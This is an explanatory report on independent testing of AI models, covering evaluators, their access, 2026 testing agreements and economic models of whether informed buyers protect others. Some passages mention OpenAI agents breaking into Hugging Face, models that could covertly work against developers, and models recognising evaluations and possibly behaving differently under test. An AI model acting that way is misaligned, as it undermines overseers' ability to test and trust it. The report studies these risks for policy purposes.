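# Whether independent testing of some AI models makes all developers safer

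## What independent testing of AI models is and which developers it reaches

Independent testing, also called third-party testing, is when an organisation examines an AI model or its safeguards without building the model or working under its developer's direction. Most of the models tested are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few dozen non-profit groups, government institutes and firms do the testing. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone hack a computer or make a pathogen, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving the user. They publish part of what they find.

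These evaluators examine some developers' models closely, others lightly and many not at all. A developer whose model nobody has examined might make it safer in response to what happens to its competitors, or it might change nothing and save the money. Likewise, when some customers read test reports, products may or may not become safer for customers who don't.

### Kinds of testing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts tests by who carries them out. The developer's own staff do first-party testing, and its contractors do second-party testing. Third-party testers have no such ties to the developer. They are far more numerous, since thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, and they have more varied backgrounds than a developer's employees.

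Contractors and independent testers can be hard to tell apart, because outsiders who see a model before release usually have a contract with its developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these contracts are almost always confidential and negotiated case by case. A workable way to distinguish the two groups is by who decides what to test and what to conclude. By that standard, some of what the industry counts as third-party work does not qualify as independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors: checking the developer's own tests, applying different methods of the assessor's choosing, and adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Under the third use, a specialist who builds a test to the developer's specifications is closer to a contractor.

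Tests also differ in what they measure. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually by giving it questions or tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Safeguard testing measures how well the developer's protections work, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically test capabilities first. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they add protections and test those.

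Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully, for example by disguising a forbidden request as fiction. It is a common way to test safeguards, and evaluators also use it to look for deception.

An audit is broader than a test of one model. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or the organisation meets a standard. They count a review by the non-profit evaluator METR as one of the first real examples. METR reviewed a report in which the developer Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models.

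These tests can show that a safeguard is breakable, but they can't guarantee that a model is safe, because a red-teamer's failure to break a safeguard shows little. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research called it "very difficult" to make sure that results mean much beyond the specific settings of the test.

### Who tests, and on what access

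The private evaluators tend to specialise. METR studies what AI systems can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, Transluce examines models' internal workings, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Commercial testers such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs attack safeguards. All of them are small compared with the developers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and that the whole field of dedicated safety evaluation probably employed only a few hundred people full-time.

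The largest evaluator on their list is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed so that its staff can measure the underlying capability.

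OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had held with the centre since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that in August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

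How much an evaluator can discover depends on its access, for which Brundage and colleagues give four levels:

- Black-box access is what any customer has: the evaluator puts in questions and reads the answers.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the workings, for instance the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
- White-box access opens up the model's weights, the numbers that training has produced.
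- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, internal documents and variants without safeguards.

At the start of 2026, most evaluators had only black-box access. Time was also short, and in some cases still is. NPR reported that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its flagship model Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

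Arrangements for outside testing deepened in the autumn of 2026. Until then, outside testers had often seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a pre-release test of the finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development.

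Anthropic announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, and in October it gave similar access to six METR researchers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

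OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), and Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

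The public sees only some of the results. Most appear as brief passages in a "system card", the report that a developer issues with a new model, and some evaluators publish fuller accounts. Government institutes publish little, though UK AISI is a partial exception; CAISI's May announcement named none of the 40-odd models. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are unusually visible because Apollo announced them and thezvi quoted them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

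### Which developers have had outside tests

*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that on 24 June the White House was still calling on Meta to submit its models for government testing. Tom's Hardware had overlooked Meta when it wrote in May that every major American frontier lab now took part. Microsoft, by contrast, had made a second agreement, with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

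Meta signed the White House accord of 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (called xAI in the May agreement). They promised, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and signing it does not show that an audit has taken place.

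| Developer | Known outside testing | Latest information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ongoing work with private evaluators and government institutes; four assessors with internal access | November 2026, ITPro |
| Anthropic | Ongoing work with private evaluators and government institutes; METR and Accenture inside the company | October 2026, Global Security Mag |
| Google DeepMind | Outside testers whom it does not name; agreement with CAISI | May 2026, CAISI |
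| Microsoft | Agreements with CAISI and UK AISI | May 2026, Fox Business |
| xAI | Variable participation earlier; agreement with CAISI | May 2026, CAISI |
| Meta | Variable participation; no agreement with CAISI at that date | June 2026, Hale |
| Mistral | Variable participation | January 2026, Brundage and colleagues |
| Chinese developers | No known third-party tests before release | January 2026, Brundage and colleagues |

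Several of these entries record agreements rather than published results. A company choosing between Microsoft's model and xAI's cannot learn from CAISI's announcement which versions the centre tested or how they performed.

Developers go untested for different reasons. Taking part is voluntary almost everywhere, and some decline. Others would have to wait. Brundage and colleagues judged that evaluators could not cope if every frontier developer asked for the most thorough kind of audit. Evaluators therefore choose cases partly by how risky the system looks and partly by how much they expect to learn from it. A small developer with an unremarkable model ranks low on both, and it may also lack the staff to host an evaluation.

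Foreign developers face legal obstacles too. China restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and the United States restricts some countries' access to AI-related data and technology. The founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, are all in the United States or the United Kingdom.

Developers also use some models only internally. Outsiders cannot buy these models and may not know they exist. A company can therefore have a good record of testing on its public products while its most capable system goes unexamined.

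Someone judging an untested model, such as a buyer, can perhaps learn something from a developer's refusal to allow testing, but nothing from a shortage of testers.

### Testing without the developer's consent

Once a model is on sale, an evaluator can buy access like any other customer. If the developer has released the weights (an "open-weight" model), anyone can download, run and retrain it. This covers a good part of the field, since Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A developer that refuses early access therefore delays independent testing of its public models but does not prevent it.

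But the terms of service of many closed models prohibit safety research, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this research. Developers also limit how many questions paying customers can send, and they sometimes change a model during an evaluation without notice, which can invalidate the results. The most serious problem is that this kind of testing comes after release, when harm may already be under way.

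### Two spillovers and some economic terms

A food inspector visits one of two restaurants on a street and posts the result online, where some diners read it. The owner cooks for everyone in the same kitchen, so if he cleans it to keep the diners who read the result, those who have never heard of the website eat safely too. This is an example of the buyer spillover, the protection that buyers who know a product's test results give to buyers of the same product who don't.

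A developer spillover is a change in the safety of an untested developer's model that comes from testing another developer's model. Restaurant inspections can have a similar effect. After a neighbour's restaurant is inspected, an uninspected owner may scrub his own kitchen because diners ask why he has no rating or because he expects the inspector next week. He may also check his fridge after reading that his neighbour's make runs too warm.

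Either can happen without the other. If the careful diners all move to the inspected restaurant, its other customers benefit, but the owner across the road can stay in business by serving people who never check, without improving his kitchen. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a developer can sell some customers a version with fewer safeguards, so that careful and careless buyers no longer use the same product.

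An AI model is partly what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Users soon find out whether a model writes working code, but not whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. Brundage and colleagues worry that this lets careless developers make the same safety claims as careful ones at lower cost.

An equilibrium is a set of choices by developers and buyers in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice. Before the inspector came, diners on the street assumed that kitchens were dirty and would pay only low prices. Cleaning cost money and diners couldn't see it, so no owner cleaned, and the diners' assumption was correct. No owner or diner could do better by acting differently alone, even if everyone would have preferred clean kitchens at slightly higher prices. Publishing inspection results can lead to a different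 equilibrium, but whether it changes what both restaurants do depends on who reads the results, what readers assume about a restaurant with no published result, and how much cleaning costs.

For AI, people who favour more testing have described it both ways. Bommasani and colleagues expect verified public information about safety to produce a "race to the top", because a developer that cuts corners will stand out. Brundage and colleagues also hope for wider participation over time, but warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear the costs while the public remains exposed to the weakest. Neither group measured the effect. Testing could reach the developers it has missed by four channels:

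- Buyers' choices: customers who check safety take their business to safer products, and developers compete to keep them.
- Inference from missing tests: buyers suspect the worst of a model that has no results to show.
- Fear of being tested next: a developer makes its model safer now because an evaluator may examine it later.
- Transfer of findings: a weakness that evaluators discover in one model turns out to exist in others, and their developers fix it too.

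## How buyers who check safety protect buyers who do not

In economics and contract law, the idea that buyers who check safety protect buyers who do not is called the "informed minority" argument. It holds only if enough customers check a product before buying it and the seller cannot tell them from those who do not.

The argument began with a 1977 model by Steven Salop and Joseph Stiglitz, in which some shoppers learn what every shop charges and the others don't. If enough shoppers are informed, everyone pays the competitive price. In 1979 Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied the idea to the fine print of contracts. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen recount in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009) how the result depends on the share of buyers who comparison shop. A large share produces competitive prices and terms, a moderate share produces a range of prices, and a very small share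 leaves the market close to monopoly. In the worked examples, between a fifth and a third of buyers had to be informed for the result to hold.

Schwartz and Wilde believed that most markets already had a significant number of informed consumers, but their evidence was thin. They cited a study of American borrowers in which about 14% of families could accurately estimate the interest rate on their loans, rising to 21% after a law required lenders to disclose it. Bakos and colleagues object that this figure measures whether people knew the rate on a loan they already had, not whether they compared lenders before borrowing.

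### When safety pays

Suppose a developer sells access to a model at price p. Serving one customer costs c_H if the model is safe and c_L if it is unsafe. The safe version costs more because, for example, filters that screen dangerous requests use computing power. A fraction α of customers, the informed share, know whether the model is safe and refuse to buy an unsafe one. The others cannot tell and buy either way.

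With a safe model, the developer earns p − c_H from every customer. With an unsafe one it earns the larger margin p − c_L, but only from the fraction 1 − α who don't know. Safety pays if

p − c_H ≥ (1 − α)(p − c_L),

which rearranges to

α ≥ (c_H − c_L) / (p − c_L).

The numerator is what the developer saves on each customer by skimping on safety, and the denominator is the profit it loses with each informed customer who leaves.

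A developer with 900 potential customers might charge each of them p = 10, with a cost per customer of c_H = 6 for a safe model or c_L = 4 for an unsafe one. The safe model earns 4 per customer, or 3,600 in total. The unsafe model earns 6 per customer, so it also makes 3,600 if 300 informed customers leave and 600 stay. At least a third of customers must therefore be informed for safety to be as profitable as skimping on it. If only 90 are informed, the unsafe model earns 4,860 and the developer skimps on safety.

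In this simple version, the protection is all or nothing. Raising the informed share from 10% to 30% does nothing for uninformed customers, while raising it from 30% to 35% protects all of them. In a market with many developers whose costs differ, protection would increase more gradually because each developer has its own threshold.

The calculation also assumes that uninformed customers like both versions equally. If they prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, the unsafe developer gains some customers while losing others, and the threshold rises.

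Much of the cost of making an AI model safe does not depend on the number of customers. A round of red-teaming and retraining costs about the same for a thousand users as for a million. If that fixed cost is F and each of N customers brings in a margin m, safety work is profitable when the informed share of customers, α, is at least F/(Nm). For illustration, $20 million of safety work would require an informed share of 2% at a developer whose customers bring in $1 billion of margin, but 40% at one whose customers bring in $50 million. Informed buyers should therefore find it easier to get large developers to invest in safety than small ones, and evaluators are also less likely to test small developers.

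### What happens when prices fall

The developer in the example chooses safety because it has profit to lose. At a price of 8, safety pays only if at least half of its customers are informed, and at 7 the share rises to two thirds. At 6 the safe model earns nothing, so every customer must be informed. Below 6 the developer loses money on each safe sale.

Competition can push the price that low. Uninformed buyers see prices but not safety, so a rival can offer them an unsafe model at 5 and still make 1 on each sale. The careful developer cannot match that price. It may keep the informed buyers at a price above 6, but the two groups are then buying different products. The informed buyers no longer protect the uninformed ones, even though there are as many informed buyers as before.

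Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler made the general point in 1981. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen 1989) summarises their model, in which sellers keep quality high so as not to lose the profits they expect from future prices above marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). Carl Shapiro worked out in 1983 how large the premium has to be. In the example, skimping saves 2 on each customer now. If all of them find out and leave before the next sale, the developer gives up p − 6 per customer in every later period. At an interest rate of 10% per period, that stream is worth ten times p − 6, so a price of 6.20 is enough to deter skimping. If only half of the customers ever find out, the price has to be 8.40, because the developer also keeps saving 2 per period on each customer who stays.

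The premium of 0.20 is small because the calculation is based on customers discovering bad quality by using the product. They don't with a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use, so someone has to tell them. Publishing test results can inform them, but it gives the developer a reason to maintain quality only to the extent that customers learn of the results and the price leaves a profit margin worth protecting.

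Uninformed buyers could perhaps treat a low price as a warning. Asher Wolinsky showed in 1983 that prices can signal quality if buyers have some information of their own and the price of good quality exceeds its cost. Cooper and Ross (1984), in *Prices, Product Qualities and Asymmetric Information*, found that under perfect competition, an equilibrium in which buyers draw correct conclusions from prices may not exist. If it does, what the price reveals depends on the shape of sellers' cost curves and the ratio of informed to uninformed buyers. Tellis and Wernerfelt (1987), in *Competitive Price and Quality Under Asymmetric Information*, found that price generally follows quality more closely as buyers become better informed, and that when few buyers are informed, more expensive products can be worse on average. Their meta-analysis of empirical studies supported the model. A buyer who knows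 nothing about AI safety could therefore learn from prices mainly in a market where many other buyers already know a good deal about it.

A careful developer can profit from being careful without charging more than its rivals. Metrick and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Price Versus Quantity*, point out that high-quality producers can gain from higher prices, larger sales or both. In the example, the careful developer gains only from larger sales, which is why a price war that removes the margin on each sale is so damaging.

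### When informed buyers do not help

*Search and Ripoff Externalities* (Armstrong, 2015) surveys models of markets in which only some consumers are "savvy". In some cases savvy consumers help the others, in some they have no effect on them, and in some they make them worse off. Small changes in a model's assumptions can change which of these outcomes occurs.

Armstrong's basic example of informed buyers helping uninformed ones is a pricing model by Hal Varian. Two sellers with no costs offer an identical product that is worth 1 to each buyer. Informed buyers go to the cheaper seller, and uninformed buyers pick one at random. Each seller can charge a high price to the uninformed buyers who happen to pick it or undercut its rival to win the informed ones, so in equilibrium both vary their prices unpredictably. With no informed buyers, everyone pays 1. Armstrong's formula implies that uninformed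 buyers pay about 0.81 on average when a fifth of buyers are informed, 0.55 when half are and 0.27 when four fifths are.

Adding sellers to this market lowers the price for informed buyers and raises it for uninformed ones. Each seller has less chance of being the cheapest, so it concentrates on charging more to the buyers who don't compare prices.

Safety is closer to the hidden charges in Armstrong's models, such as hotel minibar prices, which a guest may not consider when booking. He notes that the models largely apply to hidden quality too, with a high charge standing for low quality. If uninformed customers ignore the charge, it falls steadily as the informed share grows, which benefits both groups. In his numerical example, the charge is 0.50 when no buyers are informed, 0.33 when half are and zero when all are.

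The result changes if uninformed buyers are wary. They can't see the hidden charge, but they correctly suspect that a seller with an unusually low headline price is making up the money elsewhere. Price cuts therefore attract fewer buyers, and sellers compete less on price. In Armstrong's example, the hidden charge still falls as more buyers become informed. But the total cost to a buyer, counting both prices and the benefit from the extra, rises from 0.625 when no buyers are informed to 0.71 when half are, then falls to 0.50 when all are. For AI, a moderate number of well-informed buyers might get everyone a safer model but still leave them worse off, because they pay more for it.

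Informed customers can also benefit at the expense of uninformed ones. Suppose a product costs 10 to supply and sellers can trick uninformed customers into paying 4 extra. If three quarters of customers know how to avoid the trick, competition brings the headline price down to 9, so informed customers pay 9 and the others pay 13. British banking was similar in 2006. About 75% of account holders paid no unauthorised-overdraft fees, while 1.4 million paid more than £500 each. These fees helped fund free accounts for the rest. As Armstrong observes, the informed majority in such a market has a reason to lobby against reform.

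Whether careful users of an AI product also protect other users depends on how those careful users protect themselves. If they can only do it by refusing to buy, the developer has to improve the model to keep them. But a developer might sell a cheap chatbot and make money from whatever users reveal, unless they find the setting that stops it. Careful users then change the setting and still get the low price, and the developer has no reason to change anything for the rest.

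Checking takes time or money, so buyers also decide whether to do it at all. In Varian's market, if learning both prices costs 0.05, Armstrong finds a stable equilibrium in which about 95% of buyers check. There is another in which nobody checks, because comparing equally bad sellers is pointless. Buyers never all check in equilibrium, because if everyone else checks, the last buyer is safe without checking. Too few buyers check, since each ignores the benefit to the others.

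Regulation can make this worse. In the same example, a price cap of 0.25 narrows the differences between sellers so much that buyers stop comparing them. Both sellers then charge 0.25, whereas without the cap buyers spent about 0.10, including the cost of checking. A legal minimum for AI safety could conceivably have a similar effect if it led customers to stop reading test results, though Armstrong's example concerns only prices.

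### Why the argument does not reach untested developers

All these models assume that informed buyers can see what every seller offers. In the worked example, 300 customers leave the unsafe developer because they know its model is unsafe.

Now suppose that evaluators test developer A's model but not developer B's. A's informed customers can respond if A skimps, but B's customers can't respond to what B does, because even those who read every test report learn nothing about B's model. B's informed share is therefore zero. It sells the same number of subscriptions whether it spends 6 or 4 on each customer, so it spends 4.

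B may well lose customers who prefer to buy a tested model. Losing them would cost B money but give it no reason to improve, because those customers would not see the improvement. The condition therefore creates a buyer spillover among A's customers but does not, by itself, create a developer spillover to B.

### Whether everyone gets the same model

The buyer spillover at developer A also depends on A selling the same product to everyone. In Varian's market, if sellers can charge informed and uninformed buyers different prices, competition brings the price for informed buyers down to cost, while uninformed buyers pay the monopoly price. The number of informed buyers then makes no difference to either group.

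Sellers don't need to know which type each buyer is. Armstrong gives the example of a car dealer who offers two contracts, one that includes servicing and one with a bargain price for the car but expensive servicing later. Buyers who think about the lifetime cost choose the first, and the others choose the second.

AI developers can separate their customers in a similar way. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security agencies that refuse less often when they handle classified material. Google lets companies that build products on its Gemini models adjust some of the content filters. A security agency or a hospital can have legitimate uses for answers that a general chatbot should withhold. But a test of the version with strict filters provides little evidence about the safety of an app whose maker has loosened them, and customers who insist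 on strict filters do not protect that app's users. With open-weight models the developer loses control altogether, because users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

Sometimes customers cannot get the model that was tested. In April 2025 Meta publicised a high ranking for Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard manipulation among the documented problems and notes that consumers use such scores as a proxy for abilities they cannot assess themselves. The versions with reduced safeguards that developers give CAISI also differ from the product, so results from them don't show how the product will behave for customers.

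A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut the exhaust fumes until the test was over. An AI model that has learned to tell tests from ordinary use could come to do something similar without anyone programming it to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people. The study did not measure whether models behaved differently when they recognised a test.

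When a developer sells versions with different safeguards, customers who check safety are still well informed, but their choices no longer protect the others. When the tested model isn't the one on sale, or behaves differently under test, all customers get the same product and none of them really knows how safe it is. The share of informed customers is then effectively close to zero, however many people read the test report.

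Separate products can sometimes benefit users. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) models AI providers that have their own aims and compete for users who want different things. Under certain conditions on those aims, providers that could tailor a model to each user served every user well, while providers that had to offer everyone the same model could end up telling users nothing useful. But the model assumes that every user identifies and chooses the best provider for her, so the result does not apply to the uninformed buyers in the informed-minority argument, who by definition cannot compare providers.

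### How many buyers read

Supporters of the argument had long assumed that an informed minority of buyers existed. Bakos and colleagues looked for one among people shopping for software online, where sellers are easy to compare.

The study used browsing records for January 2007 from a research company whose volunteers had installed a program that logged every web page they visited and for how long. The 2009 version covers 45,091 households and 66 software companies. The companies all posted their licence agreements online, and the researchers left out any that made customers click "I agree" during checkout, so opening the licence was a choice. They counted someone as a reader if the licence page was open for at least one second.

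| Who counts as a shopper at a software retailer | Visits | Visits in which the shopper opened a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who viewed two or more pages | 120,545 | 55 (0.05%) |
| Anyone who viewed five or more pages | 67,769 | 50 (0.07%) |

Across all their visits that month, 6 of the 3,534 people who began to pay had opened a licence, or 0.17%. Even these figures overstate how many people read the licence, because in visits of two pages or more, half of those who opened one closed it within 29 seconds. The average licence ran to 2,277 words and would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. The published version, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), extends the sample to 90 companies and 48,154 monthly visitors, and again finds one or two readers per thousand shoppers.

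Bakos and colleagues used a version of the condition derived above to judge whether so few readers could matter. From market prices, they estimated that one valuable term, a year of maintenance and support, costs the seller about 20% of the product's price. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to supply, so c_L is close to zero and the required informed share is also about 20%, which is 200 times the 0.1% they observed. If only one shopper in a thousand reads the terms, a seller would keep a term for the readers' sake only if it cost less than about 0.1% of the price.

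Marotta-Wurgler called disclosure "great in theory but a complete failure in practice" in an interview with New York University's The Law School Magazine.

The study is strong evidence about licences but weaker evidence about AI safety. It measures only whether shoppers read the terms, and the researchers acknowledge that shoppers may have learned about them by word of mouth or from earlier purchases. Similarly, someone who has never opened a system card can hear on the news that a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice. An earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 software licences also found that almost all were harsher than the law's default rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allows. Sellers' concern for their reputation may explain this restraint, but it would protect AI users less, because reputation depends on customers noticing when something has gone wrong.

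Shoppers could learn about licence terms from review sites and technology news instead of reading the terms themselves, but Bakos and colleagues found that very few did. They picked 25 popular sites that might discuss licence terms and searched 148,552 shopping sessions for visits to pages that did. Only three shoppers had visited such a page, though about 16% of shoppers visited at least one of the 25 sites during the month for other reasons.

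Large business customers are more likely to check safety than households are, and the licence study provides little evidence about them because it followed only households. The informed share should count purchases rather than people, so a company that buys 10,000 subscriptions counts as much as 10,000 individuals who buy one each. If such companies made up 40% of a developer's sales and all of them examined test results before signing, the informed share would pass the one-third threshold in the example even if no household read the results.

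Whether this protects households depends on whether the companies want the same things households want. The legal scholar Clayton Gillette, whom Bakos and colleagues quote, thought this was the hardest part of finding stand-ins for people who don't read contracts, since one set of buyers may have very different preferences from another. A bank wants a model that won't leak its clients' files, but it has less reason to care whether the model encourages a lonely user's delusions. Large customers can also negotiate their own contracts and settings, so the developer can satisfy them without changing what it sells to everyone else.

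Informed users are part of what motivates intermediaries, such as comparison services, to do their work properly. In a model by Foucart, these services search for good deals on customers' behalf. Informed customers compare several recommendations, while uninformed customers accept the first. Under some conditions, having fewer and larger services can protect the uninformed customers, contrary to the usual assumption that more competition helps them.

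Another option is to give buyers less to read. Alan Schwartz, who helped develop the informed-minority argument, and Ian Ayres proposed in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014) to give up on the ideal that buyers read everything. Sellers would find out what their customers expect a contract to contain, and would have to put any term worse than expected in a standard warning box, with the most important first. They could not fill the box with harmless terms. An equivalent for AI would tell users only where a model is less safe than they assume, and developers could do this only for properties that someone had tested.

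## Models of AI markets in which only some users understand test results

The informed-minority argument comes from research on prices and contracts. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have built similar models for AI markets. In some, a developer can respond to a competitor's good test result by changing its price. In others, users decide whether to pay for test reports. The models are theoretical, and their numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

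### A certified developer and its cheaper rival

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a market with two developers, A and B. Each offers either a low-quality or a high-quality model, where high quality means fewer errors and invented facts. The better model's higher quality is worth v more to every user, but its slowness reduces its value to them by ℓ. It also costs the developer c more per user to run and a one-off F to build.

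A developer with a high-quality model can buy certification, such as a third-party audit. Zhang and colleagues assume that certificates are always truthful but that only a fraction λ of users understands them. The other users notice price and speed. They benefit from a reliable model if they use one, but won't pay extra for it.

Users also prefer one developer or the other for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a familiar interface. The model represents this by spreading users evenly along a line with A at one end and B at the other. The number t measures how much users dislike choosing the developer farther from them. When t is small, users switch easily and the developers compete harder on price.

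The developers choose their quality first, then decide on certification, and finally set prices. Suppose that A has a certified high-quality model and B a low-quality one. The average user then sees A's model as better by Δ = λv − ℓ, and in equilibrium

A's price = t + (Δ + 2c)/3

B's price = t + (c − Δ)/3

A's market share = (3t + Δ − c)/(6t).

A earns (3t + Δ − c)²/(18t) before paying F and the cost of certification, and B earns (3t − Δ + c)²/(18t). If both developers offer the same quality, they split the market and each earns t/2, minus F if the quality is high.

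The table gives an example with t = 1, v = 2, ℓ = 0.2 and c = 0.4, holding λ fixed.

| | Both low-quality | A certified, half of users understand (λ = 0.5) | A certified, a fifth understand (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's price | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| B's price | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| A's market share | 50% | 57% | 47% |
| A's profit before F and certification | 0.500 | 0.642 | 0.436 |
| B's profit | 0.500 | 0.376 | 0.569 |

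If half of users understand certificates, A gains 0.142 by upgrading, so it upgrades if F and certification together cost less than that. If only a fifth understand them, A would lose money even if both were free, and neither developer upgrades. The break-even share is λ = (ℓ + c)/v, which is 30% here. This is similar to the threshold for the informed share α, except that a slower model also raises it.

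When A gets its certificate, B, the untested developer, loses customers and profit. B responds by cutting its price from 1.00 to 0.87, but its model is no more reliable than before.

The formulas also use the average user, so they don't show who buys which model. If we calculate demand separately for the two groups at the prices for λ = 0.5, every user who understands certificates chooses A. Only about 7% of the others do, because they see only a slower product that costs 0.67 more. (A's share at these prices would then be 53%, which is lower than the formulas give, because averaging allows demand from the first group to exceed 100%.) Nearly all the uninformed users therefore choose B, the unreliable model, and are protected only if it improves too.

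### When the rival improves too

B earns 0.376 if it keeps its quality low while A is certified. If it upgrades, it splits the market with A and earns 0.5 − F, so it upgrades if F is at most 0.124.

In general, let g = λv − ℓ − c, the amount by which the average user's valuation of the better model exceeds its extra running cost. If λ is fixed and certification is free, the conditions in the paper simplify to:

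- One developer is willing to upgrade alone if F ≤ g/3 + g²/(18t).
- Its rival is willing to upgrade as well if F ≤ g/3 − g²/(18t).

With the numbers above, these thresholds are 0.142 and 0.124. Both developers upgrade if F is 0.10, only one does if it is 0.13, and neither does if it is 0.20.

A's upgrade makes B slightly less willing to upgrade. B would spend up to 0.142 on quality if A kept a low-quality model, but only up to 0.124 once A has a good one, because A has already won the users who care most about reliability. B may still improve, but it does so because half of all users would recognise the improvement, not because A has a certificate.

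The gap widens when users can switch developers more easily. If t falls from 1 to 0.25, the thresholds become 0.169 and 0.098. At F = 0.10, B therefore follows A when users are attached to their usual product, but not when they switch readily. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that more competition of this kind doesn't necessarily make models more reliable.

When both developers upgrade, users gain and developers lose. At F = 0.10, each developer earns 0.40, compared with 0.50 if both had stayed with low quality. Neither would gain by going back alone, because it would then earn only 0.376. Users pay 1.40 instead of 1.00 and get reliability worth 2, minus 0.2 for the slower service. Developers as a group therefore have a motive to resist certification that users understand, even if each would seek a certificate once it was available.

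If certification costs money, the order of the thresholds can reverse. With a certificate costing 0.10, upgrading alone is worthwhile only if F is at most 0.042, but the threshold for following a rival stays at 0.124. Zhang and colleagues assume that once both developers have good models, neither buys a certificate, because it would no longer distinguish them. If F is 0.10, the market then has two equilibria. Both developers may keep low quality because neither would benefit from upgrading alone, or both may offer high quality because either would lose customers by cutting it.

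This looks like a spillover between developers, since one developer's certified upgrade can make its rival's upgrade worthwhile. But it depends on the rival getting full credit for a good model without paying for a certificate. If B had to spend 0.10 on its own certificate, it would follow A in upgrading only if F were below about 0.024. The high-quality equilibrium also requires each developer to notice immediately when the other cuts quality, even though most users never notice.

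### The quality trap

Zhang and colleagues call it a "quality trap" when neither developer upgrades even though society would gain if one did. This happens because a developer can charge only for reliability that users recognise, even though everyone who uses the better model benefits.

In the example with λ = 0.5, A would serve 57% of users with the better model, whose benefit exceeds its extra running cost by 1.4 per user. Society would gain about 0.79 minus F, after a small deduction for users who end up with a developer they like less. A itself would gain only 0.142 minus F. If F is between 0.142 and 0.79, building the better model would benefit society, but no developer builds it. With λ = 0.2, the same happens for every positive F up to about 0.65.

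Making test results easier to understand narrows the trap. Zhang and colleagues argue that standardised evaluations, which let users compare models, would raise λ for the whole market. If λ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, a developer will upgrade alone at any F up to 0.389, and its rival will follow at any F up to 0.278. Of the factors in the model that an evaluator could influence, λ has the greatest effect on whether B upgrades too, but only if B can get its own AI model certified.

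### Users who pay for reports

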